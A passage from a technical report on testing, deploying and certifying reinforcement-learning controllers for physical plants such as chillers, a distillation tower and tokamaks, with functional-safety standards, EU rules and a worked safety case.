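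Small changes in the requests can eliminate the guarantee. Suppose random gusts change the quadrotor's speed with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second at each 0.05-second step. L is then about 3.9 per radian. If α = β = 0.5 and e₀ = 0, requests that change by a total of 0.1 radians (6 degrees) reduce a guarantee of 97.5% to 58%, and a total change of 0.25 radians (14 degrees) reduces it to zero.

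Weaker gusts make L larger. Without any noise, two slightly different angles lead to different next states, so no finite L exists. The equations for the simulated quadrotor contain no noise, so the experiment cannot confirm the formula's numbers, but it supports the general conclusion that better tracking preserves safety. Rabiei and colleagues ran the policy from 100 starting states for each setting of the inner controller, and failures occurred only when that controller was both slow and poorly damped. For the other settings, zero failures in 100 runs rules out only failure rates above 3%, which is higher than the policy's training target of 2.5%. The full model was also a simulation, so transfer to a real quadrotor is untested.

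### Hardware in the loop and supervised trials

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real control computer to a simulated plant. It can expose late messages, wrong units, rounding errors and calculations that take too long. Suppose the computer must respond within 100 milliseconds and usually takes 40, but takes 130 in one step out of 10,000. At ten steps a second, it misses the deadline about 3.6 times an hour. A short test of the software alone could easily miss these delays. Testers should also delay and corrupt sensor readings, because a single late reading can take a filtered plant outside its safe set, as an earlier section showed.

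Trials on the plant usually start with the learned controller receiving live measurements and proposing commands while the existing controller stays in charge. This reveals unreasonable proposals and faulty inputs, but not how the plant would respond. The operators then let the new controller act within a narrow range, far from the limits, and widen the range as evidence accumulates. The trials should also include the deliberate fallback takeovers recommended earlier, because a smooth trial may never trigger one.

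Human supervision complicates the failure count because, when an operator takes over and nothing goes wrong, nobody knows whether the controller would have failed. The cautious approach is to count every takeover as a failure unless a replay in a validated simulator shows that the plant would have stayed within its limits. Even then, the trials provide too little data to bound the rate of rare failures. For example, the real-car tests of SOOPER and Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning had only three to five training runs per setup.

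### Logs a tester should demand

| Log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each proposed command, the command sent and the reason for any change | How much the safety record depends on the filter |
| The smallest margin to every limit in each run | Near misses and gradual drift towards a limit |
| The predicted range and the measured next state | Calibration errors in the model |
| Computing times, late readings and failed optimizations | Steps on which the filter's guarantee did not apply |
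| Each fallback takeover, with its predicted and actual cost | An overconfident model or a weak fallback |
| Cost and peak for every episode and every training run | Severe failures hidden by an average |
| Weather, load, equipment condition and software version | Which hours count as evidence for the installed controller |

Safety margins provide evidence of risk long before a failure does. If a vessel has a limit of 90 degrees and its highest daily temperature rises from 80 to 87 over the trial, the risk has grown even though the failure count is still zero.

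Testers can use the predicted ranges for the calibration check described earlier, but they should count misses separately for each operating condition. A 95% range should miss about 50 of every 1,000 measurements, so 50 misses in total looks normal. But if all 50 occurred among the 100 measurements taken at the highest temperatures, the range was wrong half the time in the conditions where accuracy mattered most.

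## Learned controllers in operating plants

Reinforcement learning has controlled real equipment for periods ranging from a fraction of a second to more than four years. Some well-known examples of "AI control" do not count because the AI only made recommendations. In November 2026, the chemical company Evonik described AI models that had cut steam use in its separation plants by about 6%. The models imitate a process simulator and recommend settings on a dashboard, and a person decides what to do. A 40% cut in Google's cooling energy, reported in 2016, also came from neural-network recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics later objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility.

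In five documented cases, a policy trained by reinforcement learning did send commands to the equipment. Two cases involved cooling, one at the chiller plants described earlier and the other in two server rooms at a Chinese data centre. The third involved a distillation tower in Japan. The other two involved tokamaks, TCV in Switzerland and DIII-D in California. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas, hot enough for nuclear fusion.

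| | Chiller plants | Server rooms | Distillation tower | TCV | DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy set | Temperatures, flows and numbers of machines | Fans and water valves of up to 11 cooling units | Two valves | Voltages of 19 magnet coils | Power of particle beams and microwaves |
| Where it trained | On the plant | On logs | In a simulator | In a simulator | In a simulator |
| Learning on the plant | Yes, retrained daily | No | No, but engineers revised it between runs | No | No |
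| Limits | 59 on commands, 24 on sensor readings | Temperature penalties in the reward | Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks | Penalties and early stops in training | Minimum and maximum for each command |
| Override | Operators, or automatic return to the old controller | Operator chose how many units it ran | Operators and existing safety systems | Conventional controller until a set handover time | No command after an input error or conflict |
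| Length of trial | Three months at each of two sites | Over 2,000 hours | 35 days, then routine use | About a second or less per run | Short plasma discharges |
| Measured gain | 9% and 13% less energy | 14–21% less cooling energy relative to server energy | About 40% less steam | Current and shape within the desired accuracy | No figure |
| Recorded violations | Some, at a rate similar to the old controller's | None | No takeover or off-specification product in 35 days | Steady errors in some quantities | No count |

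### Chillers that kept learning

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, apartments and a clinic, so their controller had to learn on the plants. The old controller had left about ten times as much data as the new one produced. Because the old controller had varied its commands too little, they eventually trained the new one only on data from its own operation. Before installing a new version, they tested it against a few dozen relationships known to cooling engineers, such as that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy.

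Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the limits on commands. It discarded a combination if any predicted reading, plus one standard deviation of its ten networks' predictions, would cross a limit. For example, with a water limit of 45°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F, it would discard a combination with a predicted temperature of 44.7°F. It usually chose the combination that ranked best after a penalty for uncertainty. On 5% of steps, about 14 times a day, it instead tried a promising combination whose result was uncertain.

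This resembles the safe-exploration methods described earlier, but with a small safety margin. If the prediction errors were Gaussian with that standard deviation, a setting at the edge of the permitted range would still break the limit about 16% of the time. Luo and colleagues report that they found it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within limits, but the sites could tolerate small violations.

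The old controller took over again if the learned one broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no acceptable settings. Someone then had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume. A shield acts before the plant leaves its limits, whereas this fallback could act after a violation. That delay is acceptable if the water only gets slightly too warm, but not if a vessel could burst.

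The comparison with the old controller was unusually careful. The two controllers ran on alternate days, and the analysis excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This design largely solves the problem of estimating how the baseline would have performed. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines had little spare capacity. Both trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so they provide less evidence about prolonged operation at peak load.

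The controller also learned to compensate for a mismatch between two temperature sensors. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so the controller requested 47°F to get water at the 45°F limit in the pipe. This saves energy if the pipe's sensor is correct, but the water is over the limit if that sensor is the faulty one.

### Policies trained before installation

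The server-room policy learned from logs alone. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, included the temperature limits as penalties in the reward. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the penalty is proportional to

ln(1 + exp(T − limit)).

The penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The formula discourages violations but does not forbid one that saves enough fan power. As an added precaution, the data centre's operator at first let the policy run only 4 of the 11 units in a room. After good results, the operator allowed 6 and then all 11.

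By the 3/n rule, 2,000 hours without a violation rule out only violation rates above about one per 667 hours, or one every four weeks. Even this bound treats all the test periods as one trial, although the policy did not always control the same number of units.

The energy saving covers only the cooling units, not the chillers. The policy tended to run the units' fans more slowly and open their cold-water valves slightly wider, and wider valves can make the chillers use a little more energy.

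Zhan and colleagues compared their policy with other methods on a 22-server test rig because violations were too risky in a working data centre. In six-hour runs, their policy never let the temperature exceed the 22°C limit. Conservative Q-learning, whose conservatism applies to unfamiliar actions rather than high temperatures, controlled temperature poorly.

Meta trained its cooling policy in a simulator because a policy that learned on the live system might overheat the data center. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a pilot that began in 2021 used 20% less fan energy and 4% less water on average. The company reports that temperatures stayed within specification.

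ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, used reinforcement learning to control a distillation tower that conventional controllers had failed to automate. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover waste heat. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, describes the project in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. After training in a simulator, the policy made recommendations for six months, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted. It moved the valves directly only after that period. Alarms and interlocks, which automatically block dangerous operations, stayed active throughout.

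No operator took over from the AI during the 35-day test in 2022. However, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not considered.

The plant installed a revised version that April, so the 35 days are not direct evidence about the policy now in use. Sakura's report of more than four years without model-related problems is stronger evidence, though it is not a count of violations. The steam saving is relative to manual control, which may be easier to improve on than the automatic controllers in the cooling trials. Sakura gave these figures at a conference held by Yokogawa, which co-developed the algorithm and sponsored the coverage.

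### Tokamaks

A plasma can become unstable too quickly for a person to intervene. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a test on TCV with a tall, narrow plasma whose vertical deviations grew at a rate of 1,400 per second. The learned controller acted 10,000 times a second, so a deviation grew by about 15% between commands, which corresponds to a = 1.15 in the one-variable plant.

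A single neural network replaced the usual set of magnetic controllers. It typically trained for one to three days, with 5,000 simulations running at once, and then ran on the machine without further adjustment. Each simulated run used a different plasma resistance, pressure and current profile, within ranges based on past experiments. If the policy crossed an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, the run ended with a large negative reward. The penalty taught the policy to avoid the limits in simulation but did not prove that it would avoid them on the real plasma. Degrave and colleagues leave a mathematical analysis of robustness to future work.

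In the basic test, the root-mean-square error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres for its shape, against desired accuracies of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. These errors are averages over 0.9 seconds, so they do not bound the peak error. The plasma controller makes 10,000 decisions in a second, as many as the chiller controller makes in 35 days, but a second of operation covers a much narrower range of conditions.

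On DIII-D, more of the protection is outside the policy. Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory built PACMAN (Prediction and Control Using Machine Learning), a framework that connects learned models to the machine's measurements and actuators. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes five experiments in detail, only one of which used reinforcement learning. *Nuclear Fusion* has since published the work, according to *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (Nuclear News, 2026).

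In that experiment, the policy's objective was to keep the plasma's pressure on target and form internal barriers that reduce heat loss. It requested heating power every 50 milliseconds. PACMAN sends no command if a necessary measurement is faulty or if two controllers make conflicting requests. Otherwise, it restricts each command to a fixed range.

Restricting commands protects the plant from extreme inputs but does not keep the plant's state within limits, as a safety filter does. Sending no command is not a proven fallback either. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and they suggest adding a planned shutdown sequence.

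PACMAN also makes policies easier to replace. gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, reports that building the framework and installing the first model took months, while installing the second took a couple of days. This speed helps researchers, but each new policy starts without an operating record.

### How practice compares with the theory

None of the five cases came with a regret bound or a proof that the plant would stay within its limits. The closest to a guarantee was the chiller controller's check on its own commands, which covered the commands but not the plant's response to them. The chiller and server-room teams relied on models learned from data to predict that response, and the other three relied on simulators. All five kept conventional controllers or safety checks in place.

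The theorems for SOOPER and Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning require a plant that doesn't change and can be reset, so they would not have covered all these cases. Engineers made several changes to the software that carried out the controller's commands during the chiller trials, and the distillation tower runs continuously, without resets. Tokamaks meet the reset requirement better because each discharge starts afresh.

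Practice matches theory most closely in its starting point, since each site already had a way to run the plant, much like the safe starting policy that many of the theorems require. An older trial, reported in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018), also resembles the linear theory. A learner with little prior knowledge explored a working server floor for a few hours. According to a NeurIPS reviewer, it used safe random commands to fit a linear model, then optimized its commands with that model. The 2021 algorithm with the T^(2/3) regret bound also explores first and then controls.

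The reported savings measure regret against the old controllers. For every 100 kilowatt-hours the old chiller controllers would have used, the learned controller used about 91 at one site and 87 at the other, so its regret was about −9 and −13 kilowatt-hours. Its regret against the best safe policy is unknown because nobody knows what that policy is for a real plant. An average saving over three months also doesn't show that the learned controller stayed ahead of the old ones at every point, as conservative exploration requires.

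### What five successes leave unknown

Companies seldom publish failed trials, so these cases cannot show how often learned controllers fail. Suppose 50 plants each ran an 840-hour trial, the length of the ENEOS test, with controllers that fail once every 2,000 hours on average. About 33 of the trials would finish without a failure. If only those plants published their results, the published record would contain no failures.

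Fusion researchers have published some weaker results. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) reports two discharges on DIII-D and describes them as demonstrations rather than statistically significant improvements. The typical error was 20% of the average target for plasma rotation and 52% for electron temperature. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), the conventional controller had a lower steady error than the learned one in simulation, but the learned one handled missing sensors better. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports shape errors below 2 centimetres at low plasma pressure, but the errors grew as pressure rose. The policy had trained mostly on plasmas without the extra heating that raises pressure.

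The successful industrial trials also tested the policy together with the protections around it. Without logs of the commands those protections changed or blocked, an assessor cannot tell whether the policy was safe or the protections corrected its mistakes.

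## Certifying a learned controller

The owner of a chiller plant can accept slightly warm water during a trial. But if a controller's failure could injure someone, an assessor usually has to examine its design before the controller runs, and the assessor needs more than a good operating record.

### What an assessor asks for

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. One example is a trip that automatically shuts off a heater when a vessel gets too hot. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard, IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic safety systems and their software. Refineries and chemical plants use a version written for them, IEC 61511. The collection that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition of IEC 61511's main part, with a 2017 amendment.

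The work follows a lifecycle, whose phases the equipment maker ABB lists from first concept to decommissioning. For a vessel that can overheat, the main steps are:

1. Engineers identify the hazards and estimate how often each would occur without protection, for example one overheating every ten years.
2. They decide how far to reduce each risk and write safety requirements, such as "cut the heater's power within two seconds if the vessel passes 88 degrees".
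3. They assign each requirement to specific equipment, along with a required failure rate.
4. They build and install the equipment and show that it meets each requirement.
5. They maintain and test it, and analyse every later change before making it.

The assessor should be able to trace each test to a requirement and each requirement to a hazard. This is difficult with a neural network because no identifiable part of it implements a requirement such as "cut the power at 88 degrees". Engineers can test how the network behaves, but there is no line of code for that requirement that they can inspect.

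The required failure rate determines a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level covers a range of failure rates that includes its lower end but not its upper end. A manual by the instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs separates safety functions needed at most once a year from those needed more often.

| Level | Needed at most once a year: probability of failing when needed | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
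|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If the vessel would overheat once every ten years without a trip and the owner tolerates one overheating in 1,000 years, the trip must fail on fewer than one in 100 demands, which is SIL 2.

ABB's guide to verification requires a low calculated failure rate, along with evidence about the hardware's tolerance of faults and about "systematic capability", which reflects how well the design process guards against design errors. Systematic capability matters most for software, which doesn't wear out and fails only because of mistakes that were there from the start.

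### Where the standards and laws stand

A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on the final drafts of Part 1 and the software part closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), so the 2010 edition is still current. The new edition adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and for the independence of assessors, and it clarifies how the standard applies to AI.

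That clarification uses three classes of software from *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC. Engineers can develop and check class I software with existing safety standards. Class II software needs additional methods, which are available, but class III software has no adequate set of methods yet. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes class I software, but it includes class II only in combination with another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no such provision for class III, although the hardware that runs class III software can have an integrity level. TS 22440 is unfinished, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the document's third part, which contains application examples,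 on 11 April 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It has a special category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A third party must assess these components, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers most machine-learning components, even if they stop learning before installation, because training itself is a form of evolution. A manufacturer who reads the term more narrowly should get the assessor's agreement early. The category covers only components that perform safety functions, so it excludes a learned controller that only saves energy.

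The AI Act also has rules for safety components, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed in July 2026. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to an explanatory recital, performance optimization alone is not a safety function. But an optimizing controller may meet the second criterion if its failure could burst a vessel. An independent protection layer helps the owner argue that such a failure would endanger nobody, but the definition doesn't specify how much weight to give other equipment.

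The same amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime for high-risk products. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own high-risk rules apply from that date to the remaining product groups, such as pressure equipment, and from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

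The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 and a revised concept paper on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) expects evidence about a system's intended function, operating limits, training data, robustness and monitoring after installation. The 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning later. That extension will need different evidence, because a policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data, whereas supervised learning uses a fixed set that an assessor can examine. The assessor must therefore also examine the simulator and the reward.

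### Evidence for the theoretical assumptions

Wear, faults or maintenance can invalidate any assumption behind the safety proofs after approval, so an assessor needs evidence for each assumption and a way to detect when it no longer holds.

**Smoothness.** Engineers can sometimes derive a Lipschitz constant from equipment data. If fully opening a cooling valve lowers the temperature by 10 degrees, and the effect is proportional, each percent of opening changes the temperature by 0.1 degrees. A worn valve may stick and then jump by 10% when the command changes by 1%, which makes the true constant ten times as large. A position sensor on the valve can detect the jump. No instrument can measure the bound B in Gaussian-process proofs, so the earlier objections still apply.

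**Noise.** The best evidence for a bound on disturbances is a physical limit, such as the maximum flow of cold liquid through an inlet pipe. Operating records are weaker evidence because they contain few extreme disturbances, and the safety of assuming Gaussian noise depends on how common those are. Suppose that every crossing of a limit is dangerous and the controller acts ten times a second. The upper end of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, then allows a crossing probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step. With Gaussian noise, the limit must be 6.2 standard deviations from the mean to achieve this. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate, crossings are 31 times as common. New equipment upstream could easily cause such an increase.

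**A true model inside the confidence set.** Data can contradict a confidence set but cannot prove that it contains the true model. Engineers can support the initial set with design tolerances, inspections of fouled equipment and supervised tests. Once the controller is running, they can use the calibration checks described earlier. Faults are the main threat because they can change the form of the equation. When a valve is stuck, the next temperature no longer depends on the command, and no value of the parameter *a* describes that.

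**Exact measurement.** Real sensors have errors, so the proof has to use an error bound. Calibration records and comparisons between sensors can support that bound, but comparisons won't reveal a fault that the sensors share. For example, three thermometers calibrated against the same faulty reference will agree with one another and all be wrong.

**A fixed plant.** An assessor can accept slow wear if the set of models allows for it and the approval has an expiry date. Suppose the model parameter *a* is 1.1 with a clean heat exchanger and rises by 0.01 a month. If the set extends to 1.3, *a* takes 20 months to reach the limit, so yearly cleaning keeps it inside the set. But if the learner has used data from the fouled exchanger to narrow the set to between 1.18 and 1.25, cleaning returns *a* to 1.1, which is outside the set. Maintenance staff should restore the original, wider set after cleaning.

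The existing controller's record may be the strongest evidence available that the starting policy is safe. Even so, 20 years without a violation is only about 175,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, that bounds the failure rate at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, just short of SIL 1. Operators may also have prevented some violations. Once the learned policy takes over, the old controller's valves may sit unused and seize, so staff have to test them regularly.

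### 95% confidence and failures per hour

Suppose a theorem guarantees, with 95% probability, that a controller stays within its limits for 10,000 hours. Dividing the remaining 5% by 10,000 gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which looks like SIL 1. But many of these theorems give the same 95% for a run of any length, so dividing by 100,000 hours would appear to give SIL 2 for the same controller.

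The division is wrong because the 5% is usually the probability of a single event, that the confidence set misses the true plant. If 100 plants use the method, about five may have a wrong model from the first hour. The theorem doesn't cover what happens in those five. If each of them has a dangerous failure every 100 hours, the average rate over all 100 plants is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 50 times the upper end of SIL 1. If the wrong models cause no dangerous failures, the average is zero.

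An integrity level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously in service. Its calculation includes random faults in sensors, valves and power supplies, which the learning theorems leave out. A test result such as "with 95% confidence, the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour" combines a bound on the equipment's failure rate with a measure of how strong the evidence is. An assessor needs both, and even 99.9% confidence cannot substitute for a failure rate.

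Chance constraints are closer to a rate because they apply to each step, but the usual values of δ are far too high. With δ = 0.001, even if the 36 violations expected each hour formed a single excursion, one excursion an hour would be 100,000 times the maximum rate for SIL 1.

### An independent protection layer

The usual way around these difficulties is to certify a simple protection layer and give the learned policy no safety credit. The assessor assumes that the policy may send any command its hardware allows, at any time. ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report includes this arrangement, in which conventional safety functions protect AI-controlled equipment, and the proposed scope of its *Artificial intelligence* guidance in TS 22440 keeps it. Under a similar EASA principle, AI tools in aviation organizations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

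The argument works because the protection layer's failure rate limits the accident rate. Suppose the layer develops a dangerous fault once in 100 years on average, and a yearly test finds any fault. The layer is then out of order about 0.5% of the time. A policy that needs the layer once a year causes an accident about once in 200 years. A policy that needs it every hour causes an accident almost as soon as the layer breaks, so accidents happen about once in 100 years. A worse policy cannot raise this rate, as long as a working layer can handle everything the policy does.

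This condition requires the policy and the layer to be independent. If they share a thermometer, one wrong reading can cause errors in both. They should also have separate logic, valves and power supplies, and the policy's computer should be unable to change the layer's settings. Frequent trips can wear out the layer's valves and raise its failure rate. A learned policy can also come to rely on trips, as it can on a filter, if the reward doesn't penalize emergency cooling. Designers should penalize trips during training and count them in operation.

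A run-time monitor that checks commands can also serve as the protection layer. Aircraft engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. The monitor has to be simple enough to certify. The barrier check for the one-variable plant takes a few lines of code, whereas a predictive filter needs an optimization program that reliably finishes on time. A monitor built from neural networks raises the same certification problem as the learned controller.

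### When the safe state is hard to reach

A protection layer is easiest to justify when switching everything off is safe. That is not the case for the one-variable plant from the filter examples, with *a* up to 1.3, disturbances of up to 0.5 and commands between −1 and 1. If a trip at 1 degree above target does nothing more than cut the power, the deviation can reach 1.8, 2.8 and then 4.2 degrees, exceeding the limit of 3.

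The trip therefore needs active cooling, and the ordinary cooler is too weak. It can bring the temperature back from a deviation of at most 5/3 degrees, and the policy may send full heating for one step before the trip acts. To keep the next deviation within that limit, the trip would have to act at only 0.13 degrees above target. Disturbances alone can move the temperature by 0.5 degrees, so the plant would trip constantly.

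The engineers can install a stronger emergency cooler or use a monitor that blocks unsafe commands. A monitor avoids the cost of new equipment, but the bound a ≤ 1.3 then becomes part of the monitor's safety function and needs evidence that matches the required integrity level.

For an aircraft in flight or a plasma in a tokamak, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing. The protection layer then has to switch to a fallback controller that can handle any state the policy leaves the system in. Certifying that controller can be nearly as hard as certifying the policy. Unnecessary trips are also risky, since restarting a chemical plant can be more hazardous than running it steadily.

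### The case for certifying the policy itself

These limits are the main argument for certifying the policy. If no simple layer can protect the plant, people's safety depends on the policy whether or not anyone counts it as a safeguard. A protection layer can also permanently reduce performance, as an overly strict filter does. A policy proven to place few demands on the layer would reduce the risk further. In the earlier example, a policy that needed the layer once in ten years would cause an accident about once in 2,000 years.

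Engineers can produce evidence for a small, frozen network by verifying it formally on a model of the plant, as Solanki and colleagues did for a learned value function, or by restricting it to choosing from a list of certified controllers. They still need to support their assumptions about the plant. A claim of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour amounts to claiming at least SIL 1, and supporting it by testing alone would take the 300,000 failure-free hours calculated earlier. The evidence of systematic capability would have to come from methods that are not yet settled in TS 22440.

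For most process plants, certifying the protection layer is currently better than certifying the policy, because engineers already know how to do it. Certifying the policy makes sense when no adequate protection layer exists. Even then, a claim about a restricted set of commands is easier to defend than one about everything a large network might do.

### Changes after approval

Freezing the policy is the simplest way to keep an approval valid. The controller can continue to collect data, but its behaviour changes only when engineers release a new version. If the policy has safety credit, each release needs an analysis of what the change affects, regression tests and possibly a new assessment. A controller that retrained daily, like the one for the chillers, would need this every day. Without safety credit, a new version mainly affects performance and how often the protection layer acts.

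Bounded updates allow some learning without a new assessment each time, because the engineers certify the whole permitted range in advance. In the earlier example, the controller could switch freely among gains k between 0.8 and 1. A separate check must reject any value outside that range, including one caused by a software error.

Updates to a safety filter need stricter treatment. If data narrow the range of a to between 0.9 and 1.1, the filter in the earlier example permits deviations of up to 3 degrees. If fouling later raises a to 1.3, a 3-degree deviation can grow to 3.4 degrees even under full cooling. A sensible rule is to let the filter become stricter automatically, provided it still has a safe command available, and to require approval before it becomes more permissive.

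The European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly prohibits changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes the machine makes while learning. Manufacturers must enable a log of safety-software versions, kept for five years after each upload. For self-evolving machinery, software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year.

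A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, but the term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not plan and that create or increase a risk in a way that requires certain new protective measures. According to the recitals in the text from the Council of the EU (2023), manufacturers should include foreseeable software updates in the original risk assessment. A documented range for k fits this approach well. An unplanned retraining could fall outside the legal definition and still invalidate the engineering evidence, so owners should not use the definition as their only test for re-approval.

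### An outline safety case for the one-variable plant

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose exceeding the target temperature by 3 degrees starts a runaway reaction that could burst the vessel, while excessive cooling only spoils the batch. The owner tolerates one burst in 10,000 years. The vessel has a relief valve that fails less than once in 100 demands, and operators shut the plant down whenever the valve opens.

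The protection layer has its own thermometer, accurate to 0.1 degrees, and reads it at every step. At a reading of 0.95 degrees above target, it disconnects the policy's heater and cooler and starts emergency cooling of 2 degrees per step until an operator resets it. To allow for fouling, the engineers assume that a may be as high as 1.4. If the layer has not tripped, the true deviation is below 1.05. In the worst case, the policy then sends full heating, and the next deviation is

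1.4 × 1.05 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.97.

The layer trips at that reading. Emergency cooling lowers a deviation of 2.97 to at most 2.66 after one step, 2.22 after two and 1.61 after three. A policy that keeps the true deviation below 0.85 never causes a trip.

The engineers assume that the policy may cause demands continually, so they use the hourly column of the table. At SIL 2, the layer has fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in 114 years. With the relief valve, a burst occurs less than once in 11,400 years, which meets the owner's target.

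| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating is the only serious hazard the policy can cause | Hazard analysis, including excessive cooling | A new product that reacts dangerously when cold |
| A working layer keeps the deviation below 3 degrees | The calculation above, equipment ratings and a yearly supervised test of a | Heavier fouling, larger disturbances or a stronger heater |
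| The layer responds within one step | Timed tests on the installed equipment | New software or a slower sensor |
| The layer meets SIL 2 | Component failure data, design records and regular tests | Missed tests or valves worn by frequent trips |
| The policy cannot disable the layer | Separate sensor, logic, valve and power supply | A shared network or power supply |
| The relief valve fails less than once in 100 demands | Sizing calculations and inspection records | A blocked vent |

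None of this evidence depends on how the policy learned or how well it controls the temperature. The owner can retrain the policy without reopening the case, as long as the new version uses the same hardware and does not wear out the protection layer with frequent trips. Installing a 20% stronger heater would reopen the case, because the worst deviation would rise from 2.97 to 3.17 degrees. The engineers would then have to lower the trip point to about 0.82 degrees and test the layer again.
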